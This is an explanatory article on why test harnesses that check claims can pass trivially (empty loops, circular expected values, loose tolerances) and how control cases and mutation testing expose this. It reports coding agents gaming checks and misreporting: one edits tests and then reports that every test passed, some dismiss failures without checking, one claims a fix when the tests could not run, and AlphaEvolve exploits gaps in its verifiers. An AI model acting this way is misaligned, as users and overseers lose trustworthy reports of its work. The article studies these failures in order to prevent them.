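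In an earlier comparison, Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge translations of Chinese university entrance exam problems. People had already labelled each translation as right or wrong. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, the direct judgement got 0.85 and the round trip got 0.65. About 93% of the translations that the round trip accepted were right, compared with 73% for the direct judgement, but the round trip accepted only half of the right translations, while the direct judgement accepted them all. (The paper is inconsistent about which verdict it counts as positive, but this reading fits its later remarks about false positives.) So the round trip scored lower because it rejected too many right translations, but it was better at avoiding false passes.

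Amster and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with most of their gain coming from fewer false alarms. This may be because their prompts told both models which differences to ignore, but the two studies also used different models and kinds of error.

Both methods can miss the same mistake. Mei and Douglas describe a theorem about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists these zeros, which are complex numbers, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all of them in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, so the theorem's assumptions could never hold, as in Kimina's translation of the step about 3ˣ = 5. The direct judges, LeanScorer and the back-translation all accepted the Lean version. A mechanical check found the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with something else and testing whether the proof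 still worked.

These results all concern formal specifications. None of the studies tested blind back-translation on Python harnesses, so applying the results there is an inference. A contract or theorem statement is short and already expresses a single proposition, whereas the reader of a harness has to work out the proposition from loops, random inputs, tolerances and skipped cases. Amster and colleagues say that their results don't cover material too long to read in one pass. But the reason for hiding the claim doesn't depend on the language of the code, and the extra step takes only one more model call.

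### Proving equivalence and showing cases

If two versions of a statement are in a formal language, a program can sometimes prove them equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this with rules from two Texas legal codes. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A formal tool checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original wording, by an automatic measure, as rules that passed.

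A translation can pass this check and still be wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, an accurate English description of it will leave the condition out too, and so will the second translation, so the two logical versions will agree. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that avoids this, in which one process formalizes the user's request, another independently formalizes the code, and a verifier compares the results. The full design is untested in the paper, and two independent translations can still contain the same misreading.

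Proving equivalence is rarely practical for Python harnesses, but the assistant can check it roughly by having a second model write its own harness from the written statement, without seeing the first one. The assistant can then run both on the same set of correct and deliberately broken functions. If one harness accepts a function that returns an empty list and the other rejects it, the two test different statements.

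Such a disagreement is also worth showing to the user. Amster and colleagues mention ARTEMIS, a tool for writing requirements about the order of events. It shows users sequences of events that fit one reading of a requirement but not another, and lets them accept or reject each sequence. For the sorting claim, the assistant could write: "Given [3, 1, 1], a function that returns [1, 3] would pass this test. Should it?" The question helps only if the user knows the right answer, which is less likely when the claim is new or highly technical.

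### Wrong expected values

Even when the code tests the right behaviour, it can compare the result with the wrong answer. Suppose a user claims that the largest number of pieces you can get from a pizza with n straight cuts, without moving the pieces, is 2ⁿ. The assistant writes:

```python
for n, pieces in [(1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 8)]:
    assert 2**n == pieces
```

The harness passes, but the claim is false. A third cut can cross each of the first two at most once, so it passes through at most three pieces and adds at most three. The maximum for three cuts is therefore 7. A blind description wouldn't help much, because the code does compare 2ⁿ with a number of pieces for each n. The only error is the 8, which probably came from continuing the doubling pattern that misled the user. To catch it, the assistant has to get the expected value without using the formula, for example by counting the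 pieces in a drawing.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a pass on a coding agent's own tests was weak evidence that its work was correct. Ten agents each built 73 software features in several stages, and the researchers checked every stage with hidden tests. In 161 of the stages, some agents finished with their own last test passing and others with it failing. On average, 52.9% of the agents whose own test passed also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those whose own test failed.

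Some failures happened because agents kept building on earlier mistakes they hadn't noticed. But Wang and colleagues also found 239 stages where the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, yet the hidden tests failed, even though there was no failure just before. In just over half of these, the agent had misread the specification or got the logic wrong. They point out that a test can target the right behaviour and still contain the wrong expected result. They checked 60 such stages to see whether the hidden tests were at fault. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the expected behaviour, and in the other 26 it followed from the specifications or the existing code.

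Cuadron and Gupta found that a passing test run was a similarly weak signal in BOBA, where agents worked through chains of 20 requests on real Python projects. Submissions made after a passing run failed the hidden tests for that request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. This comparison understates the difference because most submissions followed a passing run, but the figures imply that the others failed only about 9% of the time.

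A wrong expected value in a test can lead an agent to break correct code. In one reported case, an early request specified an output format with no colon after a name, and the agent, Claude Fable 5, implemented it correctly. Two older tests still expected the colon. During a later, unrelated request, the agent saw those tests fail, added the colon, which broke the format requested earlier, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

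### Tests that demand more than the claim

A harness can also be too strict. Suppose the claim is that a function finds a shortest route between two towns, and the harness compares its answer with the route that a well-known library returns. If two routes tie for shortest, the function may return the other one and fail the test even though the claim is true. The harness requires the function to return the same route as the library, which is more than the user claimed. It should check that the route is valid and that its length equals the length of the library's route.

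BOBA suggests that this kind of error is common. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a request alone, then ran the suites on the human developers' program, which was known to be correct. The program passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. Between 11% and 24% of the suites couldn't run, which may account for some of the failures. BOBA doesn't report how many of the other failures came from extra demands and how many from wrong expected values, but in either case, a suite that ran and failed the correct program was testing something other than the request.

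Stricter test suites didn't reliably catch more wrong programs. GPT-5.6's suites accepted the correct program least often, at 30%, and caught about half of the wrong programs. GLM-5.2's suites accepted the correct program 42% of the time and caught 84% of the wrong ones. The detection figures come from only 7 to 20 projects per model, so the ranking is uncertain.

Professional developers' tests have the same problem. A model re-examined 1,733 of the 4,787 failures in BOBA's main experiment and labeled 795 of them as cases where the hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The researchers treat these labels as indicative. They had also removed 14 chains from the benchmark because a hidden test only worked with the developers' own implementation of an earlier request.

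When test code fails, the assistant should find the part of the statement that the failing line tests. If no part of the statement matches that line, the failure is not evidence against the claim, but the assistant should check this rather than assume it. In FeatureArc, agents finished 367 stages with a failing test of their own, and in 321 of them the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. The agent had run the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

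## Making sure the check can fail

When a test fails, an agent can run it on the original code to find out whether its changes caused the failure. A passing test needs a similar comparison, because it is easy to accidentally write a test that passes whatever the code does.

The claim that 2ᵖ − 1 is prime for every prime p holds for p = 2, 3, 5 and 7 but fails at 11, because 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89. The first five programs below are meant to test this claim, and all finish without an error. They use `isprime` and `primerange` from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics.

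### Tests that cannot report a failure

```python
for p in [2, 3, 5, 7, 11]:
    print(p, isprime(2**p - 1))
print("All exponents checked")
```

The output includes the line "11 False", so anyone who reads all of it will see the counterexample. But the program has no *assertion*, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false, so it ends with "All exponents checked" whatever the results are. A program has this problem if it prints its results and does nothing differently when one of them is wrong.

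In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted the statements in tests that coding agents wrote while working on software issues. For all five models, the tests contained more statements that print values than assertions, on average, whether or not the agent solved the issue. Printing values is a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, but it tests nothing unless someone reads the output and knows what it should be.

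*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified what five coding agents had added to 86,156 test files in public projects. In 80.2% of cases the agent had added no assertions or only weak ones. The share of tests that can't fail is probably much lower, because an agent that edits an existing file may rely on assertions already in it, and because the paper counts a plain true-or-false assertion as weak. `assert isprime(2**p - 1)` is an assertion of that kind, and it would be a good test here. In newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current ones may do better.

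The next program has an assertion but throws the result away:

```python
for p in [2, 3, 5, 7, 11]:
    try:
        assert isprime(2**p - 1)
    except Exception:
        pass
print("PASS")
```

In Python, a failed assertion raises an exception, and the last two lines of the loop make Python ignore it. Programmers add lines like these so that one bad input doesn't stop a long run. This is safe only if the program records each exception and reports it at the end.

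### Tests with nothing left to test

```python
exponents = [p for p in range(100, 2) if isprime(p)]
bad = [p for p in exponents if not isprime(2**p - 1)]
assert not bad
```

Here the programmer has swapped the two bounds, and `range(100, 2)` is empty in Python. With no exponents to test, the code finds no bad ones, so the assertion holds. A loop that asserts `isprime(2**p - 1)` for each p in `exponents` would also pass, because the assertion would never run. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found 14 tests with this flaw in their own software, including three that guarded its security. Their first scanner for such tests detected only one of these two forms.

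They also found the flaw in 47 of the automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task, all in code they had already reviewed and released. One task was to repair a financial ledger. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all transactions. The instructions forbade deletion, but the check didn't test for it.

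Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to the law report series on its reference list. When the researchers gave it an invented case from a series not on the list, it found no citations, and so no invalid ones.

The remedy is to assert first that the cases exist. There are 25 primes below 100, so `assert len(exponents) == 25` would have exposed the swapped bounds. For the ledger, Bhardwaj and colleagues now check that every original transaction is still there, which also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. They warn that if the required number is too high, the check will reject correct work.

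Counting the cases at the start doesn't help if the program drops the important ones later:

```python
for p in primerange(2, 40):
    m = 2**p - 1
    if any(m % q == 0 for q in primerange(2, min(m, 1000))):
        continue          # skip numbers with a small factor
    assert isprime(m)
```

A number with a smaller factor would refute the claim, so skipping numbers with small factors, which may look like a way to save time, removes counterexamples from the test. The program tests eight of the twelve exponents and skips 11, 23, 29 and 37, which are the only counterexamples in the range. A `continue` or an `if` before the assertion is a sign of this problem. If the program also printed "8 tested, 4 skipped", someone could ask what the four had in common.

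### Assertions that accept too much

```python
for p in primerange(2, 40):
    m = 2**p - 1
    assert isprime(m) or m % 2 == 1
```

Since 2ᵖ − 1 is always odd, the second half of this assertion is always true, so the assertion passes whether or not the first half is true. An `or` like this can appear when a test fails and the assistant adds the observed result as a second acceptable answer.

A program can find many of these patterns automatically. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, asked agents to rebuild 200 existing programs from their behaviour and documentation, and needed a large set of tests for each one. An agent wrote most of the tests, and a *linter*, which examines code without running it, flagged the weak ones for revision. The linter has 21 rules. Some cover missing assertions, ignored exceptions, unguarded loops and assertions with "or". Others cover patterns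 such as these:

| What the linter flags | Why the test is weak |
|---|---|
| The only assertion is that the program exited normally | Any program that doesn't crash passes |
| The test looks for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters | Wrong output may contain it too |
| An `if` contains an assertion and has no `else` | When the condition is false, the test checks nothing |
| The test itself writes the file that holds the expected output | The output may match only because the test saved it there |
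| The test checks that a file exists but not what is in it | An empty file passes |
| Every assertion only rules something out | Empty output may pass |

The linter checks only the form of the code, so it can flag a good test. For example, it can flag a correct test that every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, because the test contains an "or". The linter can also miss a test whose form is fine but whose expected value is worthless.

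### Expected values that depend on the claim

Suppose the claim is now that a user's function, `fast_isprime`, correctly identifies every prime:

```python
def reference(n):
    return fast_isprime(n)

for n in range(2, 10_000):
    assert fast_isprime(n) == reference(n)
```

Both sides of the comparison run the same function, although the name `reference` suggests an independent answer. The harness would therefore pass for any function that gives the same answer twice. Real cases are usually harder to spot, for example when two library functions with different names call the same routine. To find such cases, the assistant has to trace the values on both sides back to where they come from.

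An expected value can also be a copy of the function's own output. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, gave GitHub Copilot a function called `find_sum` that wrongly added 1 to every sum. Copilot wrote tests that expected the wrong answers:

```python
def find_sum(a, b):
    return a + b + 1

assert find_sum(1, 2) == 4
```

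Some tools produce such tests systematically, because they run each new test on the current code and discard or rewrite the ones that fail. If the code is wrong, this removes the tests that would have shown it. Mathews and Nagappan tried two of these tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, on 287 faulty student programs. CoverAgent discarded 470 tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one, and CoverUp discarded 400. Of the final test suites, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. Both tools used GPT-4o, a much older model, but an assistant today makes the same mistake whenever it edits a test until the test passes.

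A test can legitimately copy its expected values from a program's output if that program defines the right answer. ProgramBench takes its expected values from the original programs because it tests whether the rebuilt versions behave the same way.

In physics, the circularity often comes from a fitted constant. Suppose a user claims that the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is proportional to its length, so that T = kL for some constant k. The assistant writes:

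```python
length, measured = 1.00, 2.006      # metres, seconds
k = measured / length
predicted = k * length
assert abs(predicted - measured) < 0.001
```

The program calculates k from the measurement and then uses k to "predict" the same measurement, so the prediction would match any measured time. The claim is false, because the time for a small swing grows with the square root of the length. A pendulum 0.25 metres long takes about 1.00 seconds, but the formula with this k gives 0.50.

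A real test needs a measurement that wasn't used to choose k. Testing a formula with more constants takes more data. For example, T = a + bL can exactly match any two measurements at different lengths, so only a third measurement can show that it is wrong. Trying many formulas and keeping the one that matches is also fitting, even if the final program has no adjustable constants.

### Vacuity in hardware verification

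Engineers who verify computer chips have long known about the problem of the empty list. They use a *model checker*, a program that checks whether every possible run of a design meets a specification. One common specification is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A design that never sends a request meets it, so the model checker reports success even if the part that issues grants is broken.

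Kupferman and Vardi call this vacuous satisfaction in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Building on work by Beer and colleagues, they give a general method for detecting it and for producing an *interesting witness*, which here is a run that meets the specification and contains a request. An engineer who sees such a run knows that the specification applied to at least one request.

One way to detect vacuity is to change part of the specification and check the design again. If "grant" is replaced with an event that can never happen, any design that sends a request should fail. A design that still passes never sends a request. *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) relates this check to another, which changes the circuit instead to see whether a faulty circuit would fail the specification.

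The same trick takes a few seconds in Python. The assistant replaces the condition that tests each case, such as `isprime(2**p - 1)`, with `False` and runs the harness again. If it still passes, either the harness tested no cases or something discarded the results. This exposes the swapped bounds, the ignored exception, and a run with Python's `-O` option, which switches off all `assert` statements. In the program with the swapped bounds, the assistant has to make the change in the line that builds `bad`, because changing the last line to `assert False` would make the program fail and hide that the list was empty.

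For an assertion with "or", the assistant has to replace one half at a time with `False`. `False or m % 2 == 1` still passes for every exponent, so the half about primes had no effect on the result. This replacement won't reveal the filter that skipped the counterexamples, because eight harmless cases still reached the assertion.

A vacuous pass is not always a mistake. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every case found in real projects as a problem. In mathematics, there are no odd perfect numbers below a million (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors), so any claim about all odd perfect numbers in that range is true. The assistant should report that the range contained no such number, since a bare "passed" would suggest that it had tested some.

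### When another operation makes the test pass

Sometimes an assertion runs and its condition depends on the code, but something other than the operation in the claim makes the condition true. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) found an example of this in Django, a Python web framework.

Programs often hold text in memory before sending it to the screen or a file, and a `flush` command sends it at once. Django wraps the output stream in an object of its own, and because of a bug, calling `flush` on the wrapper did not flush the stream underneath. The official test replaces that stream with a stand-in that records every call, and then does the following:

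1. It writes "Working..." through the wrapper.
2. It flushes the wrapper.
3. It writes "OK".
4. It asserts that the underlying stream's `flush` was called.

Gao gave the bug to two small coding models. Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the wrapper so that every write flushed the stream, but left the wrapper's own `flush` broken. The test still passed, because the writes in steps 1 and 3 triggered the event the assertion checked for. Gao traced the calls and found that none came from step 2. The other model, Devstral Small 2, repaired `flush`. Its version also passed, so the test did not distinguish between the two repairs.

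Gao solved this by clearing the stand-in's record after a write, calling `flush`, and then checking for a new event. The Qwen version failed this test, while Devstral's version and the official fix passed. The Qwen version also raised an exception when writing to output objects that have no `flush` command, which had worked before.

Gao then deleted step 2 from the original test, and even the correct versions still passed, probably because Python flushes the wrapper when disposing of it, which also triggered the event. Deleting the operation is useful for testing any harness. If the test passes without the operation, the assertion needs to be more specific, whether or not the code is correct.

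This is one bug and one faulty repair, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But speed tests can easily go wrong in the same way. If a harness times the old function first and the new one second on the same file, the new one may look faster only because the operating system has already loaded the file into memory. Running them in the opposite order would show this.

### Running the harness on something known to be false

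Reading the code won't reveal every trivial pass, so the assistant should also run the harness on control cases:

1. Run it on something known to be true. It should pass.
2. Run it on something known to be false. It should fail, at the assertion that is supposed to catch the error.
3. Run the same harness on the user's claim.

The second step applies Mayo's severity requirement by testing whether the harness would fail if the claim were false in that way.

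The crudest false control is a program that does nothing useful. Yang and colleagues ran their generated tests on a dummy program and discarded any that passed. In an early version, an average of 18.5% of each task's tests passed on the dummy. This fell to 3.7% when the agent writing the tests could see the linter's warnings and the results on the original and dummy programs. The new tests were also harder for real attempts to pass, and four frontier models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on them.

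A dummy exposes only the weakest tests. A control that resembles the claim is more informative, and there are several ways to get one.

A known counterexample to a similar claim can show how far a harness would have to search. Suppose the harness tests a user's new rule for recognising primes for every n up to 100,000. Under Perrin's rule, an older one of the same kind, a number n > 1 is prime exactly when it divides the Perrin number P(n). The Perrin numbers start with P(0) = 3, P(1) = 0 and P(2) = 2, and continue with P(n) = P(n − 2) + P(n − 3). The rule works for every n up to 271,440 and fails at 271,441, which is 521².

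The assistant can replace the user's rule in the harness with Perrin's rule, which has a rare exception. Perrin's rule passes, so the user's rule could also pass and still have an exception just as rare. If the loop runs to 300,000, the harness correctly rejects Perrin's rule.

**A falsified claim** is the user's claim with a small change that makes it false. For the claim that 1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (1 + 2 + … + n)², the assistant could change the cubes to fourth powers. At n = 1 both sides are still 1, but at n = 2 the left side is 17 and the right side is 9. If the test code passes the altered claim, it may have tested only n = 1 or compared a formula with itself.

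Small changes to the claim test the harness better than large ones, because a harness with a loose tolerance might reject a formula that is off by half but accept one that is off by a thousandth. The assistant should also confirm by hand that the altered claim is false in at least one case, since if the user's claim is wrong, the change might correct it. For example, 1² + 2² + … + n² = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/5 is false, but changing the 5 to a 6 makes it true.

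**Planted errors** are useful when the claim is about a program. In *mutation testing*, a programmer or a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The copies are called mutants. A mutant that fails the tests is "killed", and one that passes "survives". Consider this function for leap years:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
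```

A harness compares it with Python's own `calendar.isleap` for every year from 1950 to 2050. Both agree, so the harness passes. Four mutants give these results:

| Change to the function | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `y % 4` becomes `y % 3` | Killed | It counts 1950 as a leap year |
| No century year is a leap year | Killed | It gets 2000 wrong |
| Every fourth year is a leap year | Survives | The nearest years it gets wrong are 1900 and 2100 |
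| `y % 400` becomes `y % 16` | Survives | It gives the right answer for every year |

The third mutant exposes a gap in the harness, and adding the year 1900 closes it. The last mutant behaves exactly like the correct code, because a year divisible by 100 is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400, so no test can kill it. When a mutant survives, the assistant should look for an input that the mutant gets wrong and add it to the harness. If there is no such input, the mutant's survival does not indicate a gap in the harness.

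One test in ProgramBench includes a planted error. It compresses 4,096 random bytes with a program called zstd, confirms that zstd accepts the compressed file, then overwrites one byte in the middle and requires zstd to reject the result. The design is good, but it has a small flaw because the test always sets the byte to 255. If the byte was already 255, the file doesn't change and a correct program fails the test. With random data, that should happen about once in 256 runs.

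### What each outcome means

| True control | False control | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails at the right assertion | The harness can detect this kind of error, so a pass for the user's claim is evidence against it |
| Passes | Passes | A pass for the user's claim is no evidence against this kind of error. Fix the harness, or check that the control really is false |
| Fails | Fails | The harness may reject everything, so a failure of the user's claim means little |
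| Fails | Passes | The comparison may be the wrong way round, or someone may have mixed up the controls |
| Crashes or never finishes | Crashes or never finishes | There is no verdict if this happens to either control |

Even the best result covers only the kinds of errors the controls represent. For example, a harness that catches a wrong exponent may still miss a wrong sign.

A crash can look like the failure the assistant expected. If a falsified formula contains a typing error, the program stops before it tests anything, and the assistant may conclude that the harness has caught the false claim. Gao records an error before the test begins as "unknown" rather than as a failure. In one of Gao's cases, an agent's change to Django broke a function that the test runner needed. Neither of the two requested sets of tests could start, yet the agent reported that it had fixed the bug.

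A planted error can also make a program run forever. When Bhardwaj and colleagues undid one of their own repairs to see whether a test would fail, the test never finished, so it neither passed nor failed. They recommend a time limit for each planted error, with a separate label for those that reach it.

### How often a passing test could have detected the bug

An agent that repairs a bug can use the original program as a false control. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) used this control to measure how much evidence agents' passing tests provided. In one of their examples, a program formats dates wrongly for some countries. An agent changes the code and tests that the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the change.

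Xu and Wu gave 110 real bugs to OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Across 643 runs, they recorded 3,730 checks that the model ran after it first edited the code. They repeated each check on the original buggy code, on the model's code as it stood when the check first ran, and on the developers' fix. For the buggy code and the developers' fix, they copied over the model's test files but not its changes to the program.

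In 2,548 cases, the check had passed on the agent's code and gave a usable result on the other two versions:

| Buggy code | Developers' fix | Checks | What a pass on the agent's code shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | The agent has changed behaviour that the developers also changed |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | The agent has changed something, but the check would reject the developers' fix |
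| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | The agent has not broken what the check covers |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | The agent's code shares a behaviour with the buggy code that the developers' fix lacks |

The last two rows make up 46.0% of these checks, and none of them was evidence that the bug was gone. Many were still useful, since a repair shouldn't break anything else, and agents often ran them alongside informative ones in the same run. But in 23.8% of runs without any feedback, the agent submitted a repair when its only passing checks were uninformative.

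A check in the first row can still mislead. The Django test failed on the original code and passed on the official fix, but it also passed on Qwen's faulty repair. A failure on the original code can mislead too. If a test calls a function that the agent has just added, it crashes on the original code because the function isn't there. Xu and Wu excluded such cases from the comparison.

The study also tested whether feedback would help. Each bug was run twice in each of three conditions. In one, the agent received no messages. In another, a message after a passing check reminded it that the check might cover only part of the problem. In the third, the message also reported whether the check passed on the buggy code.

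| | No message | Reminder | Reminder and result on buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with only uninformative passes | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Bugs fixed | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Reporting the result on the buggy code reduced uninformative endings by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The feedback very probably helped, but the true effect could be above or below that threshold. The feedback improved the evidence for the repairs but had no detectable effect on how many bugs the agent fixed.

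A smaller trial with a second model, gpt-5.6-terra, gave a different result. On 20 of the bugs, 40.5% of its runs without messages ended with only uninformative passes, compared with 18.9% for gpt-5.6-sol on the same bugs. The reminder lowered gpt-5.6-terra's rate by 7.5 points, and adding the result on the buggy code gave no detectable further benefit. The trial was too small to rule out a further benefit, since the confidence interval ran from 16 points better to 21 points worse.

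In another small trial, gpt-5.6-sol had to submit a plan first and complete a verification phase before finishing. Even without feedback messages, only 8.3% of its runs ended with uninformative passes, so the feedback could do little to reduce that rate.

Both models come from OpenAI and all the bugs are from Python projects, so other assistants may respond differently. The reminder takes less time, but running the checks on the buggy code added a median of only 11 seconds per run. Someone testing a new mathematical claim has no developers' fix to compare with, but can still run the harness on a deliberately false version of the claim.

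## Choosing arithmetic that can decide the question

A harness that rejects a deliberately false version of a formula can still accept the user's formula if the user's error is much smaller. The result often depends on how the program stores and compares numbers.

Most programs store numbers with a fractional part as *double-precision* numbers, or doubles, which take up 64 binary digits each. One digit holds the sign and 11 hold the size. The other 52, together with a leading 1 that the computer doesn't need to store, give 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits, whether the number is huge or tiny. If the result of a calculation can't be stored exactly as a double, the computer rounds it to the nearest one. Arithmetic done this way is called floating-point arithmetic.

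The gaps between neighbouring doubles grow with the numbers. Just above 1, the gap is 2⁻⁵², or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Above 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, the gap is at least 2, so doubles skip every odd integer. Python's own integers have no such limit, but many functions convert them to doubles first:

```python
import math

n = 10**16 + 1
print(math.sqrt(n).is_integer())      # True
print(math.isqrt(n)**2 == n)          # False
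```

The first test wrongly accepts n as a perfect square because `math.sqrt` rounds n to 10¹⁶, whose square root is exactly 10⁸. The second test is right because `math.isqrt` uses only integers.

Rounding can also make a test fail when the claim is true. In binary, one tenth has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, so Python stores a double slightly above 0.1. When it adds 0.1 and 0.2, it gets 0.30000000000000004, but the double it stores for 0.3 is slightly below 0.3. The test `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` therefore returns `False`.

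### Cancellation

When a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, their leading digits cancel, and a tiny rounding error in either number may make up most of the result.

The expression (1 − cos x)/x² approaches 1/2 as x approaches 0. At x = 10⁻⁴, Python gives a value within a hundred-millionth of 1/2. At x = 10⁻⁸ it gives 0, because cos x is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1. An assistant that tries the smaller x to be thorough would reject the true claim that the limit is 1/2. Replacing 1 − cos x with the equal expression 2 sin²(x/2) avoids the subtraction and gives 1/2 at x = 10⁻⁸.

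Language models have been worse at recognizing cancellation than more obvious errors. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models short C programs with their inputs and asked which numerical errors would occur. The average F1 score was 0.83 for division by zero but 0.61 for cancellation. The newest models scored above 0.90 overall. The answer key included some cancellations that did not damage the final result, and models tended not to count those as errors, so the scores slightly understate their ability.

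The wording of the prompt also affected scores. One model, Qwen 3 32B, scored 0.67 when the prompt only listed the types of error, and 0.89 when it also defined them and asked for an explanation of each answer. The researchers had written the programs to contain errors, so the study doesn't show how often models make such errors in their own code.

### An equation that is almost true

Since `==` rejects 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, programmers usually compare doubles with a *tolerance*, which is the largest difference they will accept. By default, Python's `math.isclose` accepts two numbers if they differ by at most a billionth of the larger one. It accepts 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, but it also accepts this:

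```python
print(math.isclose(3987**12 + 4365**12, 4472**12))    # True
print(3987**12 + 4365**12 == 4472**12)                # False
```

The equation 3987¹² + 4365¹² = 4472¹², which appears on a blackboard in an episode of *The Simpsons*, would be a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem if it were true. Each side has 44 digits, and the first ten agree. The sides differ by about two parts in 10¹¹, roughly a fiftieth of the tolerance.

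Divisibility by 3 is enough to refute the equation without a computer. Both 3987 and 4365 are divisible by 3, so the left side is too. But 4472 is not, so the right side isn't either. Checking parity or the last digit would have missed the error, since both sides are even and end in 6.

Doubles have enough digits to tell the two sides apart, so the tolerance alone caused this false pass. A tighter tolerance would catch this equation, but some pairs of different integers would still be close enough, relative to their size, to pass. Equations between whole numbers don't need a tolerance, so the harness should keep both sides as Python integers and compare them with `==`.

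### A tolerance that accepts zero

NumPy's `isclose(a, b)` uses a different rule. By default it accepts the two numbers if

|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |b|.

The 10⁻⁸ is an absolute tolerance, which stays the same however small the numbers are. Suppose a user claims to have derived the gravitational constant, which is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units, and the formula gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹. That is wrong by 25%, but the difference is only 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹, so NumPy treats the numbers as equal. The check would pass for any result between roughly −10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸, including 0.

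If the assistant switches from metres and kilograms to centimetres and grams, both numbers become 1,000 times larger and the formula fails NumPy's check. Units can't affect whether a physical claim is true, so the tolerance must be wrong.

Setting `atol=0` leaves only a relative tolerance, which fails when the expected value is 0 because no other number is within a small percentage of 0. For example, Python computes sin π as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so `math.isclose(math.sin(math.pi), 0)` returns `False`. A comparison with 0 needs an absolute tolerance, and the assistant should choose one that is small compared with the other numbers in the calculation. For a measured constant, the tolerance should reflect the uncertainty of the measurement. Physicists know the gravitational constant to about two parts in 100,000, so no one can test agreement much beyond five digits.

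Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had similar trouble in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025) with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that proposes solutions, and a harness, which they call the verifier, scores them. One of their 67 problems was to find a convex polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four other vertices. Terence Tao, who worked on the project, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that the first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal.

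That leaves a loophole, because if four vertices almost coincide, any other vertex is almost the same distance from all four. The researchers closed it by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding the vertices together no longer helped. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

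### Positive at every sampled point

Some false passes have nothing to do with rounding. Suppose a user claims that (x − 0.005)² − 10⁻⁶ is positive for every x from 0 to 1, and the assistant tests every multiple of 0.01:

```python
def f(x):
    return (x - 0.005)**2 - 1e-6

assert all(f(k / 100) > 0 for k in range(101))
```

The harness passes because the smallest value it computes is 0.000024, at x = 0 and x = 0.01. But the function is negative between 0.004 and 0.006, and equals −10⁻⁶ at 0.005. More precise arithmetic wouldn't help, because the program already computes all 101 values accurately enough. A finer grid would expose this dip but could miss a narrower one.

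A limit on how fast the function can change would let the harness check the points between grid points. The slope of this function is never steeper than 2 between 0 and 1. Every x is within 0.005 of a grid point, so f(x) can be at most 0.01 lower than the value there. If the value at a grid point is above 0.01, the function is positive up to halfway to the next grid point on either side. This proves the claim for every x from 0.105 to 1. Below 0.105 the grid values are too small for this argument, so the harness should report that part as undecided.

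This kind of proof can require a lot of computation. If the user had written + 10⁻⁶ instead of − 10⁻⁶, the claim would be true, but the smallest value would be only 10⁻⁶, so the same method would need about a million grid points.

### How the AlphaEvolve researchers made their verifiers stricter

Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit this gap too, for example when verifiers were supposed to enforce a condition such as positivity everywhere but checked it only at separate points.

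In the first problem the researchers tried, the verifier had to integrate whatever function AlphaEvolve proposed. It did this numerically, estimating the integral from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the gaps between those points and got an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of intervals. A program can integrate these without estimating values between points.

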